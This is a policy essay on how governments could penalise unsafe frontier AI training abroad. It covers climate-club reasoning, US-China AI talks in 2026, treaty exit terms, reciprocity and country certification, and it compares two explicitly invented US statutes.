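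An invented example shows why such a club can be stable. Suppose there are ten similar countries, and joining costs each of them $3 billion a year more than it gains from its own cuts. Each member's tariff costs an outsider $450 million a year. A country that leaves a club of three saves $3 billion and loses only $900 million to the other two members' tariffs, so it leaves and the club collapses. In a club of ten, leaving would mean facing nine tariffs and losing $4.05 billion, so the country stays. Countries leave when the club has fewer than seven members, and outsiders want to join once it has seven.

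A club therefore needs to start large. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

The threat is also credible in Nordhaus's model, because a small tariff tends to benefit the country that imposes it. The tariff raises revenue, and foreign sellers bear part of the cost. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

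### One outsider may be enough

Of the climate club's assumptions, the one about how much harm an outsider can do applies least well to AI. A region with 3% of the world's emissions does about 3% of the damage if it stays out of the climate club, but a single laboratory outside an AI club could cause the disaster that the club was meant to prevent.

An incomplete club can still reduce the risk of a disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one in a given year, the total risk is about 18%, and getting nine of them to stop reduces it to 2%. But this assumes that the tenth developer is no more dangerous than the others, and the developers who refuse to join are probably those who worry least about accidents.

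Staying out can also become more tempting as an AI club grows, unlike in the climate model, where an outsider saves roughly the same amount however many others join. An AI developer outside the club has a better chance of overtaking its rivals when more of them have slowed down. In the example with ten countries, suppose the gain from staying out starts at $3 billion and rises by $500 million with each member. The cost of the tariffs rises by only $450 million per member, so it always stays below the gain, and the club can't form at any size.

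The penalised country may also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports. Unlike a tariff, a ban on chip exports raises no revenue for the penalising country, and its chipmakers lose sales.

Nordhaus could also assume that members know who is complying, because most of a country's emissions can be calculated from fuel statistics. A skipped safety test is much harder to detect. His model has 15 regions, so many combinations of members could form a large club, whereas frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. A club missing either country would leave out the leading developers or their closest competitors. If the United States were the only important member, the club's penalty on outsiders would be an American penalty.

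The club model fits smaller countries better. Once Washington and Beijing had agreed on rules, a third country that needed their chips would face a choice much like the one Nordhaus describes, and it would lose more by refusing to join than it could hope to gain. The MIRI draft treaty relies on this order of events. Almost everything depends on the first agreement between Washington and Beijing, which the club model can't produce.

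### The talks between Washington and Beijing

That first agreement is a long way off, but the two governments have begun to talk. Their first exchange on AI was during trade negotiations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A few days later, President Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

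AI was one part of a larger bargain between the US and China. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists it among eight points of consensus at a summit that also produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The two countries had separately extended their trade truce by two months.

Within weeks, on 19 October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over Google's trade secrets. China published draft rules against trade-secret theft a week later, and on 16 November the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips. These measures concerned theft and access to technology, and none punished unsafe training.

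The talks continued despite the sanctions and the chip rule. On 10 November, between the two measures, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

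It is less clear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting.

### Did either side link the penalties to the talks?

Beijing connected the chip rule to its wider relationship with Washington, but apparently not to the AI talks. Its commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of counter-measures, but did not threaten to withdraw from the talks. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets the understandings as a reference to the trade truce.

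After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes the military understanding, so Beijing has not visibly committed itself to his version.

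In practice, the AI talks are barely separate from trade and sanctions policy. UDN reports that officials were preparing the November round within the trade-talks mechanism. Bessent helped to lead the first AI exchange, but he had also threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, and The Straits Times reports that his department helped to draft the latest restrictions. Chinese negotiators who meet him to discuss testing are likely to have those actions in mind.

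These two months are some evidence, though not strong, against the strongest form of the provocation argument, that any serious penalty ends the talks. Beijing had other reasons to stay calm. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027, and China was trying to preserve the trade truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was "having some patience" and still had many options.

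The talks have also been too modest to provoke much resistance. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, reported by VOA, that China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. A government under sanctions might keep discussing a hotline but refuse to discuss limits on its best laboratories.

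This episode gives even less support to the leverage argument. American officials do have something to trade. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Officials could offer licences for some of that capacity to laboratories that accept outside tests, but there is no sign that they have. The chip rule contains no safety condition, and Bessent presents it as a way to stay ahead. He may have protected the safety talks by keeping the penalties separate, but he has also given up the chance to use the penalties as leverage.

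Trump may not want to use such threats as leverage to obtain international rules. VOA reports that he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

Some likely subjects of the November US-China AI talks could nevertheless lay the groundwork for international rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides might discuss how to classify AI risks and which incidents each must report. It also wanted consequences for failing to report, though it did not suggest what they should be. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

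If Washington and Beijing agreed on a list of tests, a later penalty for skipping them would enforce a rule that Beijing had accepted. It would be much closer to the nuclear sanctions, which punished countries for breaking their promises, than to anything Washington has done to Chinese AI companies so far.

### What an agreement would aim for, and how a country could leave it

A government deciding whether to give in to pressure will want to know how long it must obey the rules and how it can get out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None sets out specific criteria for when it has achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early.

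That would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, because the benefits that members give up could be very large. Finke considers an agreement in which NATO countries and China limit computing power and can raise the limit in steps as the danger falls. It is hard to write a good condition for raising it. "AI has become safe" describes the aim, but governments would disagree about whether it was true. A fixed date is clear, but developers could spend the wait preparing to train as soon as the limit expired. A council of experts could decide, but a government that disagreed with the council might feel it had lost control of its own policy.

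Finke therefore recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider bought enough chips to train at the limit and started building, members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead.

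The four-month rule shows how much the agreement would depend on outsiders. If members expect an outsider to catch up, they will keep preparing to leave. A penalty that reliably slowed outsiders would let members commit for longer, which is perhaps the best argument for attaching one to a treaty.

Penalties on departing members, however, could discourage countries from joining. Finke argues that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and expects them to prefer one with a plausible way out. If China thought that leaving would bring American sanctions, it would have less reason to sign. A standing power in American law might also fail to distinguish, as a treaty can, between a member that gives notice and one that cheats. If Congress penalised all training above a certain size, a Chinese laboratory would face the same penalty whether its government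 had withdrawn lawfully, cheated or never joined.

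## How could a penalty be designed to deter more and provoke less?

A legislature that wants a standing power to penalize unsafe training abroad must decide who triggers the penalty, whom it targets, how fast it grows, who joins in imposing it, and when it ends. The most important choice is probably whether its own developers must obey the same rule.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

An automatic penalty raises q, the laboratory's estimate of the chance that the government will carry out its threat. But it also means that a mistaken finding leads to punishment, and it leaves the government with little to bargain over. It doesn't guarantee deterrence either, as the nuclear tests of 1998 showed. A discretionary penalty lets the government take account of weak evidence or a promising negotiation, but the laboratory may expect the government to give way.

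A law could set a deadline for officials to decide whether a breach took place. If they found one, a modest first penalty would follow automatically, and only heavier penalties would need the president's approval.

The BLADE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, has mandatory penalties but no procedure for the accused company to respond before they are imposed. It also bars the Commerce Department from publishing confidential information supplied by an American model owner unless the owner agrees. This protects informants, but a foreign company could be put on a public list without knowing the evidence against it.

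Anthropic has shown US lawmakers a draft bill with far more safeguards for the accused. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that independent evaluators would assess the risk, but only federal judges in Washington could halt the model.

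Anthropic's draft concerns releases, so it wouldn't cover a model that country A's laboratory trains and keeps at home. But a penalty for unsafe training could also separate the accuser from the judge. That would slow the process, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to show a court their sources.

### Targets and steps

Penalising the company makes sense if it has assets or business that the penalising country can reach. Penalising executives puts pressure on the people who make the training decisions. H.R. 10538, the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, would ban some offenders from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A foreign government would ignore such a ban at home, so the practical penalties for foreign executives are visa refusals and frozen personal accounts.

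Restrictions on a country's own chipmakers and cloud companies have a firmer legal basis and affect what a frontier developer needs most. Excluding a developer from the market is easy to reverse but only works if it has customers there. Secondary sanctions on foreign banks are the most provocative, since they draw other countries' companies into the dispute and invite blocking orders. It therefore makes sense to start with domestic suppliers and market access and leave secondary sanctions until last.

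Penalties that increase in steps give the laboratory a reason to stop early and the two governments time to talk, but the training run may finish first. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If the law allowed 30 days for a reply and another 60 between steps, the first penalty would come as the run ended and the second two months later. The penalties therefore have to affect what the laboratory does next, such as selling the finished model or buying chips for its successor. A single severe penalty avoids the delay but leaves the government with no further penalty to threaten.

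### Allies and an end date

A country acting alone can move quickly, but the laboratory may find another supplier. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that existing export-control groups deal with this through a "no undercut" policy, which stops buyers from shopping around for a willing exporter. Acting with allies also makes the penalty look less like one country's trade policy. But allies will want to see the evidence and may insist on a weaker rule. A's government can also aim its retaliation at whichever ally is most exposed.

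A fixed expiry date makes officials reconsider a penalty that might otherwise stay in place out of habit, but a patient laboratory can wait it out. Removal on stated conditions gives the laboratory a reason to run the required tests, provided that someone can check the results. The BLADE Act sets neither an expiry date nor conditions for removing its penalties. Its public list would name companies that carried out attacks in the past year, so a company could drop off that list and still be on the Entity List with its assets frozen.

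The rule needs regular revision as training becomes more efficient. Under H.R. 10538, the head of the proposed AI department would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. Annual revision seems better than letting the whole law expire, since a laboratory planning a long project might delay its riskiest run until after the expiry date.

### Binding one's own developers

Reciprocity means country B holds its own laboratories to the same rule it enforces against country A's. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion recommends this for superintelligence. Countries in an agreement would prevent its development at home, and could then use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies the idea to hardware. Member countries would hold their own chipmakers to requirements at least as strong as America's and restrict exports of advanced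 chips to non-members.

Equal treatment helps B in court. In the shrimp dispute, the World Trade Organization objected to how the United States had applied its import ban, not to the aim of protecting turtles. Trager and colleagues list what a trade panel may consider when a government says a restriction is necessary:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
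- how far it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available

A government that lets its own laboratories skip safety tests will struggle to argue that the tests are vital.

Applying the same rule to domestic and foreign companies also helps diplomatically. China's counter-sanctions laws can apply to foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and an equal rule would weaken a claim of discrimination. Beijing could still say the measure harmed its interests. But A's government can more easily accept a rule that B's companies already obey, because accepting it looks less like surrender.

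Suppose safety tests take three months. Skipping them saves a laboratory in country A three months whether or not country B's laboratories test. If B's laboratories skip the tests too, that time keeps A's laboratory from falling behind, and if they run them, it gives A's laboratory a lead. A government that mainly fears falling behind should therefore be less tempted to cheat when its rivals are testing, while one that wants to dominate will be just as tempted.

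The United States could not claim reciprocity today. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. If the United States penalised a foreign laboratory for releasing a model without a licence, it would be enforcing a requirement that it refuses to impose on its own companies.

Senator Sanders's data-centre bill is only partly reciprocal. The U.S. Senate text would let American laboratories keep training in their existing data centres. The chip export ban would also begin on the day of enactment, so the United States would demand laws from other countries before passing them itself. The later Sanders–Casar bill is stricter at home, since nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause.

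A penalty worded the same for domestic and foreign developers can still treat them unequally. If B accepted only its own testers, A's laboratory might need an export permit to have its model examined. B could avoid this by accepting foreign regulators' assurances, as Caputo and colleagues recommend for Britain. They also recommend offering free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models, so free tests would give them a cheap way to comply.

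### Would reciprocity slow the wrong country?

Critics object that a country slows itself down by restricting its own developers while its rivals continue. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the Sanders-Casar ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues favour international rules, but they also warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the geopolitical benefits of AI may discourage governments from regulating it adequately.

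Developers might also move their training abroad. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points out that American companies could respond to a ban on data centres by building them in the United Arab Emirates or China. A reciprocal law would therefore have to cover B's companies wherever they train, which international law allows.

How much a country loses depends heavily on how the testing rule is written. Suppose tests take six weeks and a company releases a new model every six months. If the company can train the next model while outsiders test the last one, each release is delayed by six weeks, but the delay doesn't grow. If it has to wait for the results before starting the next run, it loses another six weeks with every model, which adds up to nearly six months after four models. A drafter can avoid much of this delay by letting companies prepare the next run during the tests.

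The critics are therefore right to worry about a long pause by one country, but their objection is much weaker against a short testing duty. The data-centre bill quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In line with his condition, a law could start the testing duty at home immediately but delay any limit on training size until the main rival adopted the same limit. The risk is that each country waits for the other to move first. Suspending the limit if a foreign laboratory broke it would reassure domestic companies but also give them a reason to accuse their rivals.

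### Certifying countries instead of accusing companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government had written agreed minimum standards into law and could reliably enforce them. For example, a country might have to license the development and release of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Under such rules, data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

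Members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They would refuse products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialised chips to it.

In civil aviation, the United States already bases a unilateral penalty on an international standard. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, audits how well governments supervise air safety. If American regulators conclude that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, reviews countries' laws and also assesses whether governments achieve 11 practical outcomes. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

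Certification makes the evidence problem easier. To accuse A's laboratory, B must show what happened in a particular training run, whereas an auditor would check whether A has a regulator with trained staff, legal powers and a record of using them. A's regulator would inspect A's companies, so foreigners would have less opportunity to learn the companies' secrets. A government may also find it less humiliating to fix problems found in an audit than to disown a national champion.

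The main drawback is that a country's laboratories would all keep or lose their chips together, whether careful or reckless, as under Sanders's data-centre bill. But the proposed organisation would at least judge countries by agreed safety standards and how well they enforced them. It could also inspect companies for small states that asked it to.

Good audits would take more than reading the law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries from D up to S on their rules for AI agents, giving an S only to those that have rules, permissions, oversight and traceability in place and have taken regulatory action. It relies on public searches, which can turn up a statute or a fine but can't show whether the regulator would notice a skipped test.

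Military projects are another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, which governments often regulate through unpublished rules. Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could move its most dangerous training to its military.

Governments would have to agree on minimum standards and on who judges them, and enough large markets and chip suppliers would have to pass the trade laws. This would not strictly require a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that the organisation that manages internet domain names was set up without one. They also suggest making the trade laws a condition of each member's own certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a member that spared an offender would risk its own certificate. This would make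 the threat more credible but the agreement harder to launch. If an important member left, others might follow.

China's gain from certification is less clear. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving advanced chips but not sufficient, because governments restrict the chips for other reasons too. China could set up a regulator, pass the audit and still not get the chips. If the United States wanted certification to attract China, it would have to promise at least some chips in return.

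### Two illustrative statutes

Two invented American laws show how the choices combine. The first, a Foreign AI Freeze Act, is short:

1. If the Secretary of Commerce believes that a foreign developer is training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the President shall immediately freeze its assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.
2. The Secretary need not publish evidence or hear the developer.
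3. The freeze lasts until the President lifts it.

The second, a Reciprocal AI Testing Act, has more to it:

1. No American developer, at home or abroad, may begin a run above 10^26 FLOP until a recognised tester has examined its previous model. A foreign developer must meet the same condition to keep its access to American chips, cloud services and customers.
2. The developer files the tester's certificate in a public register. The Secretary shall recognise competent foreign testers, and accept a foreign regulator's assurance if its country enforces an equivalent rule.
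3. Before penalising anyone, the Secretary shall publish the evidence, withholding only what would expose a source, and allow 30 days for a reply. An independent panel then has 30 days to decide.
4. If the panel confirms a breach, the developer loses new chips and cloud services. If the breach continues for 60 days, it loses its American customers too. After another 60 days, the President may freeze its assets.
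5. All penalties end once a recognised tester confirms that the developer has completed the missing tests and followed the rule for six months.

No government has tried either law, so this comparison is based on reasoning alone. The Freeze Act might discourage developers with money in America from doing very large training runs. But a developer that exceeds the limit faces the same freeze whether or not it does the tests, so the Act gives it no reason to do them.

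The Reciprocal Act does give a laboratory a reason to run the tests, if it needs American supplies. Suppose skipping the tests saves three months, and the chance of detection and punishment is 64%. If the penalty only took back those three months, the expected loss would be 1.9 months, and the laboratory would skip the tests. The six-month condition raises the expected loss to at least 3.8 months, more than the time saved, assuming that a month without supplies delays progress by a month. A laboratory with its own chips would lose much less, and neither law would do much to deter it.

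The two laws would also lead to different mistakes. Suppose 20 foreign developers exceed the limit, 16 of them after proper tests, and American officials detect 80% of the runs. Under the Freeze Act, the President would freeze about 16 developers, including about 13 that had done nothing unsafe. Under the Reciprocal Act, the tested developers could avoid penalties by showing their certificates, so only about three offenders would be penalized. But if A's government forbade its laboratories to file, careful ones could still lose their supplies unless their regulator vouched for them.

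Retaliation seems more likely under the Freeze Act, which openly singles out foreigners and takes effect before the two governments can talk. The Reciprocal Act gives A's government time to respond and a rule it could copy, though Beijing might still retaliate if a leading laboratory lost its chips. The Freeze Act would probably be easier to pass, since it imposes no requirements on American AI companies.
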